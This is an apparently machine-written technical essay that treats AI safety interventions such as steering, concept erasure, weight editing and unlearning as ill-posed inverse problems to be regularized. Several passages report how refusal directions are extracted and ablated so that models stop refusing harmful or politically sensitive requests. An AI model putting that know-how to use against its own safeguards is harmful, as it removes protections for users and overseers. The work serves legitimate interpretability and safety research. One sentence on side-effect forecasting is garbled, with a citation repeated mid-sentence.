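# Inverse Problems and Regularization Theory in the Design of AI Safety Interventions

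## What are inverse problems, and how can a safety intervention be seen as one?

An inverse problem involves working back from an effect to its cause. In a CT scan, for example, the machine measures how much X-ray energy passes through the body from many angles, and a computer infers what tissue was in the way. Predicting the effect from a known cause is called the forward problem, and is usually easier. Many inverse problems are unstable, meaning that a tiny error in the data produces a huge error in the answer. Regularization theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with this instability by replacing the unstable problem with a nearby stable one, which introduces some bias.

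AI safety researchers face the same kind of problem. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, may flatter its users or give instructions for making a weapon. Researchers often try to fix this by changing the trained model's activations or weights to weaken the unwanted behaviour while leaving everything else as it was. They know the change in behaviour they want, but must work out which change inside the model will produce it.

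### Blurring and deblurring

The standard example of an inverse problem is deblurring a photograph. *The Image Deblurring Problem* (Austin, Español and Pasha, 2022) begins with the Hubble Space Telescope, which reached orbit in 1990 with a mirror ground to slightly the wrong shape. Astronauts fitted corrective optics three years later, and until then mathematicians found ways to sharpen the pictures by computation.

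The forward problem is to compute the blurred picture from the sharp one. The vector x lists the brightness of every pixel in the sharp picture, and b does the same for the blurred one. An out-of-focus lens spreads light meant for one pixel into its neighbours, so each brightness in b is a weighted sum of brightnesses in x. Blurring is therefore linear and can be written as b = Ax, where each column of the matrix A is the blur produced by a single lit pixel. The inverse problem is to find x from b, and the obvious method is to multiply b by the inverse of A.

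This fails badly. Austin and colleagues blurred a small greyscale picture and added random noise amounting to 0.1% of the blurred image, too little to see. Exact inversion then returned an image that looked nothing like the original. Embree (2025), in *Regularizing Ill-Posed Inverse Problems*, got a similar failure without adding noise. Embree blurred a barcode sampled at 570 points and inverted the blur on an ordinary computer, and rounding errors alone produced values more than 100 times too large.

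Intuitively, this is because blurring removes fine detail. Two pictures that differ only in fine texture look nearly the same once blurred, so a small difference between two blurred pictures can correspond to a large difference between the sharp ones.

### Hadamard's three conditions

Early in the twentieth century, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out the conditions a problem must meet for this kind of direct solution to be safe. Clason (2020), in *Regularization of Inverse Problems*, states them for an equation Tx = y, where T is the forward map. A solution x must exist for every possible y, be unique, and depend continuously on y, so that the solution approaches the true solution as the data approach their true values. An equation is well-posed if it meets all three conditions and ill-posed otherwise.

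Failures of existence and uniqueness have a standard fix. If no x fits the data exactly, we take the one that comes closest, called the least-squares solution. If many fit equally well, we take the shortest. These rules give a single answer whenever a closest fit exists, and the map from data to that answer is called the pseudoinverse. Choosing the shortest solution is partly a convention, since being short does not by itself make a solution more likely to be the true one.

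Instability is harder to repair. Clason illustrates it with differentiation. Suppose an instrument records a smooth curve with a slight ripple added. Even a tiny ripple has a steep slope if it oscillates fast enough, so the error in the derivative can stay large while the error in the curve shrinks to zero.

A linear problem with finitely many unknowns cannot break the continuity condition, and both digital photographs and neural networks have finitely many. The error in the answer has a bound, but the bound may be too large to be useful. Numerical analysts call such systems ill-conditioned, or discrete ill-posed problems. *Statistical inverse learning problems with random observations* (Abhishake, Helin and Mücke, 2023) adopts a looser definition of ill-posedness, which covers these systems and is the one that matters for language models. Under this definition, a problem is ill-posed if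 it lacks a unique solution or is sensitive to small disturbances of the data.

### Singular values and the amplification of noise

The singular value decomposition shows where the sensitivity comes from. Any matrix A factors as UΣVᵀ, which means that there are perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … and matching perpendicular output directions u₁, u₂, … such that A turns each vⱼ into σⱼuⱼ. The numbers σⱼ, listed from largest to smallest, are the singular values. A therefore stretches or shrinks each principal direction separately, without mixing them. The input directions that A sends to zero make up its null space and have no effect on the output.

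Inverting A then means splitting the data into components along the output directions and dividing each component by its singular value:

x = Σⱼ (uⱼᵀb / σⱼ) vⱼ

Dividing by the singular value σⱼ turns an error of size δ along uⱼ into one of size δ/σⱼ, so a singular value of 0.001 magnifies the error a thousandfold.

Embree gives an example small enough to check by hand, using a matrix with rows (1, −0.05) and (1, 0.05), which are almost parallel. The input (1, 1.25) produces the data (0.9375, 1.0625). If the first number is raised by 0.0125 and the second lowered by the same amount, inversion returns (1, 1), so the second entry is off by 0.25. The matrix has singular values of about 1.41 and 0.07. The error in the data lies entirely along the weak output direction, the one with the smaller singular value, so inversion makes it about fourteen times as long.

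Blurring matrices are far worse. In the photograph that Austin and colleagues use, the largest and smallest singular values differ by about thirteen orders of magnitude, with no gap to separate useful directions from unusable ones. The strong directions are smooth patterns, which blurring hardly alters. The weak ones are rapid oscillations between light and dark, which blurring averages out to almost nothing. An ordinary photograph has little of its content in those oscillations, and in its blurred version their components shrink roughly as fast as the singular values do (the discrete Picard condition). Random noise, however, spreads about evenly over all directions, so it eventually exceeds the signal in the weak directions, where the formula divides by the smallest numbers.

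### Tikhonov regularization

The best-known remedy is to stop insisting on an exact fit. Choose the x that minimizes

‖Ax − b‖² + λ‖x‖²

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term measures how badly x fits the data. The other penalizes long solutions, since magnified noise makes a solution long. The number λ is the regularization parameter, and it sets how heavily the penalty counts. The minimizer has a closed formula, x = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀb. Seen along the principal directions, the formula multiplies each term of the direct inverse by a filter factor, σⱼ²/(σⱼ² + λ). Where σⱼ² is far above λ the factor is close to 1 and the term passes almost unchanged. Where it is far below λ the factor is close to 0 and the term all but disappears. Other filters exist, with other shapes. (Embree and Austin and colleagues write the penalty as λ²‖x‖², so their λ is the square root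 of the one here.)

Regularization introduces bias, so even perfect data no longer give a perfect answer. Embree's barcode example shows how it can still help when data are noisy. With noise of about one part in 10⁸, Embree tried five parameters and rounded the recovered values to black or white. In the notation used here, λ = 10⁻¹⁰ and λ = 10⁻⁶ recovered all 570 positions, λ = 10⁻¹⁴ got three wrong, and λ = 10⁻²⁰ and λ = 1 gave useless barcodes. The range of λ that worked is unusually wide, and much of that width comes from knowing in advance that every value had to be black or white. Without such knowledge, the range would be narrower.

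The Russian mathematician Andrei Tikhonov introduced the method in this form in 1963, for problems in which the unknown is a whole function. David Phillips developed a similar method at about the same time. Statisticians reached it from a different problem. In 1970 Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard published it as ridge regression, a way to stabilize regression coefficients when the explanatory variables are highly correlated, which is again a problem of small singular values. Abhishake and colleagues explain that, for a linear forward map, recovering an unknown function from noisy random samples is equivalent to kernel regression, a standard problem in machine learning, so error bounds for one also apply to the other.

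### Four ways of changing a trained model

Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position has a vector of activations, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities for the next token. An intervention can change the activations while the model runs or change the weights, which are the numbers set during training.

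Steering adds a vector to a model's activations. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) describes the usual method. Researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in one trait, such as formality, record the activations at a chosen layer, and average the differences to get a steering vector v. At run time the activation h becomes h + αv, where the coefficient α sets the strength of the steering and a negative α steers away from the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath used 50 pairs for each trait and a layer halfway through the model. Researchers can also find the vector by optimization. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds vectors just before the model converts activations into scores, and adjusts them to raise a reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model's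 output.

Concept erasure transforms the activations so that a given property can no longer be read from them. The simplest version trains a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the property from the activations, and removes each activation's component along the probe's direction. A new probe may still find the property along another direction. More careful methods compute the single transformation that moves the activations least while ensuring that no linear probe does better than a constant guess. Erasure shifts each activation according to how much of the property it contains, unlike steering with a fixed vector, which shifts every activation equally.

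Weight editing changes selected weights by a calculated amount, without further ordinary training. Inside a layer, a weight matrix W maps an input vector k, which might represent the subject of some fact, to Wk. The editor looks for a small change Δ such that (W + Δ)k equals a new, chosen output, while W + Δ still agrees with W on a large sample of other inputs. This is a least-squares problem, often with a closed-form solution. The change is permanent and is included in any copy of the edited model.

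Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data, such as passages on how to grow a pathogen. This data makes up the forget set, while a second set, the retain set, covers behaviour that should stay the same. A typical method trains the model further to perform worse on the forget set while keeping its performance steady on the retain set. The ideal result would be a model trained without the forget set. Retraining a large model from scratch for comparison is very expensive, so researchers mostly judge unlearning by how the model behaves.

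### The correspondence

Any of these becomes an inverse problem if we treat the intervention as the unknown and the desired change in behaviour as the data. The forward map takes an intervention to the change in behaviour it causes. For steering, the map consists of all the layers above the point where the vector is added.

Near the model's current state, a linear map approximates this nonlinear one. Venkatesh and Kurapath write the approximation as output(h + αv) ≈ output(h) + αJv. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations, with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each dimension of the activation. With α absorbed into v, the task is to find v such that Jv ≈ b. Weight editing and unlearning lead to an equation of the same form, with derivatives taken with respect to the weights. The approximation error grows with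 the square of α, so the approximation is most reliable for small changes.

| | Deblurring | Safety intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | The sharp picture | The change to activations or weights |
| Forward map | The blurring matrix A | The rest of the network, approximately J |
| Data | The blurred picture | The wanted change in behaviour |
| Source of error | Sensor noise | Too few prompts, imperfect classifiers or reward functions |
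| Weak directions | Rapid oscillations | Internal changes that barely move the measured output |

Each of Hadamard's conditions can fail here. Existence can fail because the intervention is too limited to produce the target. For example, Entesari and colleagues define an ideal distribution of responses, tilted towards higher reward, and note that in general no choice of vectors at their chosen layer produces it. Uniqueness fails whenever J has a nontrivial null space, since adding a vector from that space to v doesn't change Jv. Stability depends on how small the singular values of J get, which has to be measured in real models.

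Unlike a blurred photograph, an intervention has no true original to recover. The error in a reconstructed photograph is its distance from the original, whereas a safety team would accept any v that produces the wanted change and leaves the rest alone. It is then less obvious why a large spurious component in a weak direction should matter, since J hardly passes it on to the output. One reason is that J depends on the prompt, so a direction that is weak for the prompts the team used may be strong for others. Another is that the linear approximation holds only for small v, so a long vector can have effects that J does not predict. The penalty on length is a precaution against both problems, because it discourages large components in directions where the measurements give little reason for them.

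### Strength, selectivity and collateral change

The strength of an intervention is how much of the unwanted behaviour it removes. Collateral change is any change to the model's outputs or abilities besides the target, and selectivity is how little collateral change the intervention causes. An intervention that stops a model from flattering users by making it answer every question with the same word has full strength but no selectivity.

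Collateral change is common in practice. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports cross-effect matrices, tables of how steering one behaviour changes the others, for *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026)

 covers 67 behaviours on three open-weight language models. The effects were widespread and often lopsided: steering towards behaviour A might amplify B, while steering towards B suppressed A. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steering methods on how well they hit their target and on what they do to language quality, task performance, safety and reliability. No activation steering method beat the suite's baseline on the target without larger side effects overall. That result rests on one particular way of combining the side effects into a single score, and a user who cared about only one of them might rank the methods differently.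 Entesari and colleagues describe the extreme case, oversteering, in which the push drives activations away from anything that occurs naturally in the model and the quality of the text suffers.

### A worked example

Suppose a team wants to reduce flattery in a model's answers without changing their formality. For simplicity, let the change in output have two components, a reduction in flattery and a rise in formality, and let the two components of the intervention match the principal directions of J, with singular values 1 and 0.01. A unit push in the strong direction reduces flattery by one unit, and a unit push in the weak direction raises formality by 0.01 units.

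The wanted change is (1, 0). But the team has to estimate it from a limited number of sample answers, and gets (1, 0.01), an error of 1%.

Direct inversion divides each component by its singular value. That gives 1/1 = 1 and 0.01/0.01 = 1, so v = (1, 1). Error-free data would have given (1, 0). The energy of v (its squared length) is 2, and half of that comes from the noise.

Tikhonov regularization with λ = 0.01 multiplies each component by its filter factor. The factor is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.990, for the strong direction and 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.01), or about 0.0099, for the weak one. This gives v ≈ (0.990, 0.0099). The team loses 1% of the strength it wanted, and the spurious push shrinks by a factor of about 100.

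The benefit of regularization is hard to see on the prompts that the team sampled, because formality rises by only 0.01 under direct inversion and by 0.0001 with regularization. The benefit is clearer on prompts where the direction that was weak in the sample has a stronger effect. If that direction's singular value were 0.5 on another prompt, the direct solution would raise formality by 0.5 and the regularized one by about 0.005.

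The same filter would have suppressed a real request just as much. If the team had really wanted formality to rise by 0.01, the right answer would have been (1, 1), and regularization would have delivered about 1% of the part that raises formality. The method does well in this example because the wanted change lies along a strong direction of J, but the formula doesn't guarantee that a change that matters for safety will.

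## Is the search for an intervention ill-posed in real language models?

Existence, uniqueness and stability can all fail in real language models, but how badly they fail depends on how the team defines its target. Most of the evidence comes from steering, and much of it concerns refusal. Steering can switch refusal on and off, and refusal is easy to recognise in a model's answers.

### Existence

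In typical models, the linear approximation Jv ≈ b has about 50,000 equations but only 2,000 to 8,000 unknowns, according to figures from Venkatesh and Kurapath. The same v also has to satisfy the equations for every prompt, so with a hundred prompts there are a hundred times as many equations and no new unknowns. If the team specifies its target token by token, an exact solution almost never exists, and the team has to settle for a least-squares fit.

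Safety teams usually have looser targets, such as making a model refuse or stop refusing. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions this takes in two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They extracted one, two, three or five directions from activation differences across 200 contrastive pairs. Adding these directions had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and directional ablation, which removes the activation's component along them, had to stop it refusing. The text had to stay coherent in both cases.

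Ablating one direction was enough to stop refusals of harmful requests, but ablating even five did not stop refusals in general, such as those that follow an instruction to turn down every request. Ablation had little effect on these refusals in Llama, and in Qwen it reduced them but damaged the text. Some other set of five directions might work, since Wang and colleagues tried only three standard ways of extracting them. Still, the result shows that the usual methods can fail on a target as simple as "stop refusing", even when they succeed on a closely related one.

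The existence problem is different if the unknown is a prompt. Suppose a tester steers a model into misbehaving and wants to know which prompt would put it in the same internal state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no such prompt exists. Prompts are finite strings of tokens, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Steering adds a vector v to one of these points, and the chance of landing exactly on another is zero. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and covers both random steering vectors and those computed from the model's own activations.

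Mishra and colleagues conclude that successful steering is not evidence that users could trigger the same behaviour by prompting. This caution seems right, but the theorem only concerns prompts that reproduce the steered activations exactly. A prompt could produce nearly the same activations, or the same answer from quite different ones. Their searches in three models found no prompt whose activations closely matched the steered ones. This result is more relevant in practice than the proof, although no search can cover all prompts.

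### Uniqueness

Uniqueness fails if J has a nontrivial null space, because adding any multiple of a null-space vector to v leaves Jv unchanged. Infinitely many vectors then have the same effect to first order. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove this assuming the rank of J is lower than the number of activation dimensions.

It is less clear whether real models meet the condition. J has far more rows than columns, so its shape doesn't force it to have a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath point to evidence that the effective rank is low, meaning that few singular values exceed some threshold. But a small singular value is not zero, so adding a vector in the corresponding direction still changes the output a little, which makes the problem unstable rather than non-unique.

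They also estimated the size of the null space from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts, not from J. They found 57 to 63 significant directions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. This method measures where activations vary, which may differ from what the later layers respond to, and they acknowledge that they did not verify the link. Also, if each prompt contributes one activation, 200 prompts can't span more than 200 directions, so the method would have labelled at least 90% of either model's activation space as null regardless of how the model behaved.

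Their main experiment compares steering with v to steering with v plus a random unit vector perpendicular to it, for five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness). They scored the outputs with classifiers and report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, treating values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. But when they compared different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisy classifiers.

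A small d has at least two explanations that don't involve a null space. One is that the perturbation was small relative to v. It had length 1, and the paper doesn't give the length of v, but if v were ten units long, the addition would turn it by less than six degrees. The other is that a random direction overlaps little with the direction that controls formality. In 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 1/64 along any given direction. If formality depends mainly on one direction, a random addition will barely move the formality score, even if J has no null space.

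A second set of measurements covers how the logits respond to perturbations as long as v. A vector from the null space would leave the logits almost unchanged. Adding the perpendicular vector moved them 85% to 105% as far in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama, as v had moved them from the unsteered state. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that this addition moved the logits less than replacing v with a random vector of equal length did, by a ratio of 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen. But the replacement is a change √2 times as long as the addition, so a network equally sensitive in every direction would give a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Llama's lower ratios, 0.47 to 0.68, suggest that v has a stronger effect than a random direction, but not that random directions have no effect.

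They also compared the difference of means with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but the differences in effect were small (d at most about 0.25). However, two vectors that both do little will also look equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot classifier scores against steering strength, starting from the unsteered model, but give no effect size for steering itself to compare with these values. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and d was 0.19. If the effects were linear and the vectors equally long, equal effects would require the part of the second vector perpendicular to the first to be about 1.8 times as effective as the first vector. That is possible, but it seems more likely that neither vector did much.

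A simpler reason to expect non-uniqueness is that if the team measures behaviour with a single score, the forward map has only one row, and its null space includes all but one dimension. Many vectors will then produce the same formality score while differing in their other effects on the model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.3-70B, which sometimes answers a request with a clarifying question. Ablating a random direction hardly changed how often this happened. The count went from 21 to 19 out of 50 in one half of the data and stayed at 23 out of 50 in the other. But the ablation changed the text of 42 of the 50 responses in the first half and 44 of the 50 in the second.

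Experiments on refusal are more informative because the effects are large. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) extracted 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, such as refusing hate speech or saying that a request is incomplete. The cosines between them were mostly 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any one of them to Google's Gemma-2-9B made it refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. With refusal so close to 100%, there was little room for differences between the directions to show, so they may only look equivalent.

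The same directions had very different effects when ablated. Qwen-7B-Chat stopped refusing between 0.9% and 73.5% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused, depending on the direction. Even when added, the directions produced different styles of response, with some leading to moral objections and others to terse expressions of confusion. Vectors that are interchangeable on one test may therefore differ greatly on another.

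Still, some sets of directions do pass the harder test. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched activation space for cones, built on perpendicular directions, in which every direction controls refusal. It found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models tested, and ablating directions sampled from them suppressed refusal. Wang and colleagues likewise found that three extraction methods each gave a direction that controlled safety refusals in Qwen2.5-3B, both when added and when ablated. For refusal, the effective intervention isn't unique in practice, and this evidence doesn't depend on J having an exact null space.

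### Stability

For steering, the question of stability is how much the vector changes when researchers compute it from a different sample of prompts.

Simple estimates of a direction are reassuringly stable given enough examples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) studied directions obtained by training a classifier to separate examples of a concept from random examples. The variance fell roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so quadrupling N halves the typical error. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that differences of means also stabilise quickly, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For most datasets, a vector computed from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one computed from 500 pairs.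 The smaller samples were drawn from the same 500 pairs, which somewhat inflates the agreement.

A stable steering vector can still be unreliable. Across Braun's datasets, steering made the wanted answer less likely on about a third of test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

Two geometric properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would produce effective steering vectors. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each activation difference and the steering vector, which is the mean of those differences. The second is how well the activations for the two answers separate along the steering vector, measured as the distance between their means relative to their spread.

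The less the individual differences agree, the larger the sampling error in their mean, which is the steering vector. If the differences all have length ℓ and an average cosine of c with their mean, the mean has length cℓ, because the components perpendicular to it cancel. Braun found that individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable, which corresponds to c of about 0.5 and below 0.25. With N pairs, the sampling error relative to the length of the vector is about √(1 − c²)/(c√N). For 100 pairs, that is 0.17 at c = 0.5 and 0.39 at c = 0.25. Even at c = 0.25, the estimated vector would still have a cosine of about 0.93 with the one that unlimited data would give.

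So even in the poor datasets, the vector is mostly well determined, but different prompts need shifts in different directions, which one fixed vector can't provide. Braun likewise argues that a constant offset is too restricted to approximate some behaviours. Much of the unreliability is therefore a failure of existence rather than of stability. A more flexible class of interventions might contain a better solution, but it would have more parameters to estimate from the same data, which could make the solution unstable again.

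Other attempts to predict whether steering will succeed have had moderate results. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, each with its own direction. Across 89 features, a feature's steerability correlated with how crowded its neighbourhood was with similar directions, with a magnitude of 0.435. A trial run at the lowest steering strength was a weaker predictor, at 0.339. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts whether steering will work from the model's internal states during the first few tokens. It reached a macro-F1 of about 0.7 out of 1 on concepts absent from its training data. The training and test data consisted of 1.4 million steered outputs covering 150 concepts.

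Changing the form of the training prompts affects the steering vector much more than resampling them does. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, with or without instructions, worked examples and a pre-written answer. The cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Their average effects were similar, and datasets that steered well with one prompt type tended to steer well with the others. But their effects on individual questions agreed much less, and were negatively correlated for some pairs of prompt types. More data won't remove this variation, because the vectors from different prompt types converge to different limits.

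### When the regularized estimate is less stable

Jalal-Kamali reports a result that seems to contradict regularization theory. The study split 100 requests into halves and used each half to compute a direction for the clarifying-question behaviour in a space of 8,192 dimensions. The differences of means from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82, while the ridge-regularized directions had a cosine of 0.29, or an angle of about 73 degrees.

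The ridge method comes from García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, who used it to stop Chinese models from refusing politically sensitive questions. Let Δ be the difference between the mean activations of refused and answered prompts, and Σ the covariance of the activations for answered prompts. Their direction is

v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

The method discounts directions in which ordinary activations vary a lot. García-Ferrero and colleagues describe the result as more stable than a plain difference of means.

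The ridge direction is more stable than the unregularized direct inverse, Σ⁻¹Δ, but it was less stable than the difference of means, Δ. This is expected, because as λ grows, λI dominates Σ and the ridge direction tends to that of Δ. The difference of means is therefore the most heavily regularized member of the family, and the ridge direction lies between it and the direct inverse.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the true Δ is (1, 0). With 50 examples per class, the sampling error of Δ is about 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.002 in the second direction. Errors in the first direction affect only the length, so we can ignore them. One half of the data might give (1, 0.002) and the other (1, −0.002), which are almost identical. Ridge with λ = 0.0001 divides the first component by 1.0001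 and the second by 0.0002, giving roughly (1, 10) and (1, −10), which point in nearly opposite directions. With λ = 1, the results would be about (0.5, 0.002) and (0.5, −0.002), which are again almost identical.

Jalal-Kamali's halves had 50 requests each, so the estimated Σ had fewer than 50 nonzero eigenvalues in 8,192 dimensions. Ridge shrank the components along the few directions in which those requests varied, which made the components along the thousands of other directions relatively larger. García-Ferrero and colleagues had at least 562 prompts per class, which gives a much better estimate of Σ, so the lower bias of the ridge direction may outweigh its extra variance.

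The two ridge directions also ranked unseen requests about equally well. Jalal-Kamali measured this for each direction with AUC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The ridge directions scored 0.96 and 0.91, and the differences of means scored 0.89 and 0.96. Two directions 73 degrees apart can evidently pick out the same behaviour.

### Where the classical theory does not fit

This fits the classical theory poorly, because a safety team has no single true solution to approximate. A low cosine between halves is therefore a warning sign rather than an error in itself. The more direct check is to apply the vectors from both halves and compare the model's behavior. Jalal-Kamali did this with the differences of means. Ablating them cut clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other. The effects were similar but not equal, and a full comparison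 would also have to cover collateral change.

The classical guarantees also need a known noise level. They state that the regularized solution approaches the true one as the noise shrinks, provided that λ shrinks at a suitable rate. For an intervention, part of the error comes from the finite sample, and researchers can estimate it by resampling or splitting the data. The rest comes from inputs that differ from the sample, such as requests that are about a new topic or phrased another way. Because J depends on the prompt, these inputs change the equation as well as the data. Collecting more prompts like those in the sample doesn't reduce this error, and researchers can't estimate it by splitting the sample.

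## How does a spectral filter trade strength against selectivity?

Standard linear regularization methods multiply each term of the direct inverse by a filter factor, and they differ in how that factor depends on the singular value σ.

### Three filters

Truncated singular value decomposition makes an all-or-nothing choice. The factor is 1 if σ² is at least λ and 0 otherwise.

Tikhonov regularization uses σ²/(σ² + λ), which falls gradually from 1 to 0 as σ shrinks.

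Landweber iteration is gradient descent on the misfit with a fixed step size ω. It starts from x = 0 and repeatedly replaces x with x + ωAᵀ(b − Ax). Each step multiplies the undelivered part of the request along a principal direction by 1 − ωσ², so the filter factor after k steps is 1 − (1 − ωσ²)ᵏ. Clason requires ω to be smaller than 1/σ₁², where σ₁ is the largest singular value. The number of steps acts as the regularization parameter, with 1/(ωk) in the role of λ, so stopping earlier regularizes more heavily.

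The table gives the factors for λ = 0.01 and a largest singular value of 1. Landweber iteration uses ω = 0.5 and 200 steps, which corresponds to the same λ. One column shows iterated Tikhonov regularization, which solves the problem, solves again for the part of the request left over after the first solution, and adds the two solutions.

| Singular value | Truncated | Tikhonov | Tikhonov, two rounds | Landweber |
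|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 1.000 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.633 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.158 | 0.086 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

The filters are nearly the same at the two ends of the range of σ and differ most around σ = √λ, which is 0.1 here. Near that value, a small error in the estimate of σ can make truncation fully keep or fully remove a direction. Truncation is also the only one of these methods that needs the singular value decomposition itself. Li and Werner (2017) point out in *Empirical Risk Minimization as Parameter Choice Rule for General Linear Regularization Methods* that computing it is often impossible for large problems.

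### Bias and variance

A filter introduces two kinds of error. It fails to deliver part of the true request, which is bias, and it lets through part of the noise, which is variance. Let cⱼ be the component of the error-free data along uⱼ, φⱼ the filter factor, and τ the standard deviation of the noise in each direction. Li and Werner show that the expected squared error in the output is

Σⱼ (1 − φⱼ)² cⱼ² + τ² Σⱼ φⱼ²

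The first sum is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Raising a filter factor towards 1 lowers the bias in its direction and raises the variance.

This formula gives the prediction risk, which is the error after the forward map has acted. The direct risk, which is the error in the solution itself, has each term divided by σⱼ². An error along a direction with σ = 0.01 counts 10,000 times as much in the direct risk as in the prediction risk. For this reason, Li and Werner call optimality for the prediction risk "a very weak statement". In a safety intervention, the prediction risk corresponds to errors in behaviour on the sampled prompts, and the direct risk corresponds to errors in the change made inside the model.

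The error in one direction is smallest when φⱼ = cⱼ²/(cⱼ² + τ²). If the signal is three times as large as the noise, the best factor is 0.9, and if they are equal, it is 0.5. The same factor minimizes both risks, because dividing both terms by σⱼ² does not move the minimum. But calculating this factor requires the true cⱼ, which the team doesn't know.

The Tikhonov factor has the same form, with σⱼ²/λ in place of the signal-to-noise ratio cⱼ²/τ². It is therefore the best choice if the signal is strong wherever the forward map is strong. That is roughly true of photographs, but the filter would suppress a behaviour that depends on a weak direction as if it were noise.

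More data reduce the noise, but the gain can be slow. Abhishake and colleagues review error bounds for m random samples. Suppose the squared singular values fall off as 1/j² and the solution is regular enough to be written as x = AᵀAw for some w of bounded length. With the best choice of λ, the error then shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/7), so halving it takes about 11 times as many samples. No method can achieve a faster rate across all problems that meet these conditions.

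### Saturation

A solution that lies almost entirely in strong directions should be easier to recover, since the filter can discard the weak directions while losing little of the solution. Truncation and Landweber iteration keep improving as the solution becomes more regular in this sense. Tikhonov regularization stops improving beyond a certain point, an effect called saturation.

Even in the strongest directions, Tikhonov regularization leaves a fraction λ/(σ² + λ) of the requested change undelivered, or about λ/σ² when λ is small. Truncation delivers the change in full in the directions it keeps. With Landweber iteration, the undelivered fraction shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

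Noise of total length δ can contribute an error of up to about δ/√λ, while the Tikhonov bias is at least proportional to λ. Lowering λ reduces the bias but increases the noise error. The two balance when λ is proportional to δ^(2/3), which makes the total error proportional to δ^(2/3) as well. Clason proves that, unless the true solution is zero, no rule for choosing λ from the noise level alone can give a faster worst-case rate.

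Regularity can be expressed by a number ν, where a larger ν means that the solution's components must shrink faster as σ shrinks. Truncation achieves an error proportional to δ^(ν/(ν+1)) for every ν, but Tikhonov regularization does so only up to ν = 2. For a solution with ν = 8, a hundredfold reduction in noise lowers truncation's error bound about 60-fold and Tikhonov's about 22-fold. (The largest usable ν is called the qualification of the filter. Li and Werner give it as 1 for Tikhonov regularization because they count powers of σ² rather than σ.)

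Iterated Tikhonov regularization raises the limit, since m rounds leave only the fraction (λ/(σ² + λ))ᵐ of the change unmade. In the earlier flattery example, one round lost 1% of the wanted reduction in flattery. A second round would cut that loss to 0.01%, while raising the filter factor in the noisy formality direction from 0.0099 to 0.0197, still blocking 98% of the spurious push. A single round would need λ = 0.0001 to reach the same strength, which would raise the formality factor to 0.5.

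The theorem assumes infinitely many nonzero singular values, but a neural network has finitely many. If the noise is low enough, a team could set λ far below the smallest nonzero σ², and the error would then fall in proportion to δ. Saturation matters at higher noise levels, where λ lies among the squared singular values.

### Forget and retain activations

A penalty on the length of the solution treats all directions alike, but a safety team wants to protect particular behaviour. The derivation below, which is this reference's own, penalizes changes in behaviour on the retain set instead of length and gives the same kind of filter.

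Let W be the weight matrix of one layer, and let the columns of X_f and X_r be the layer's input activations on the forget and retain sets, scaled so that sums over columns are averages. Choose the weight update P that minimizes

‖PX_f + WX_f‖² + ρ‖PX_r‖²

The first term is the energy (squared length) of the edited layer's outputs on the forget set. The second is the change in its outputs on the retain set, weighted by the regularization parameter ρ. With C_f = X_f X_fᵀ and C_r = X_r X_rᵀ, setting the derivative to zero gives

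P = −W C_f (C_f + ρC_r)⁻¹

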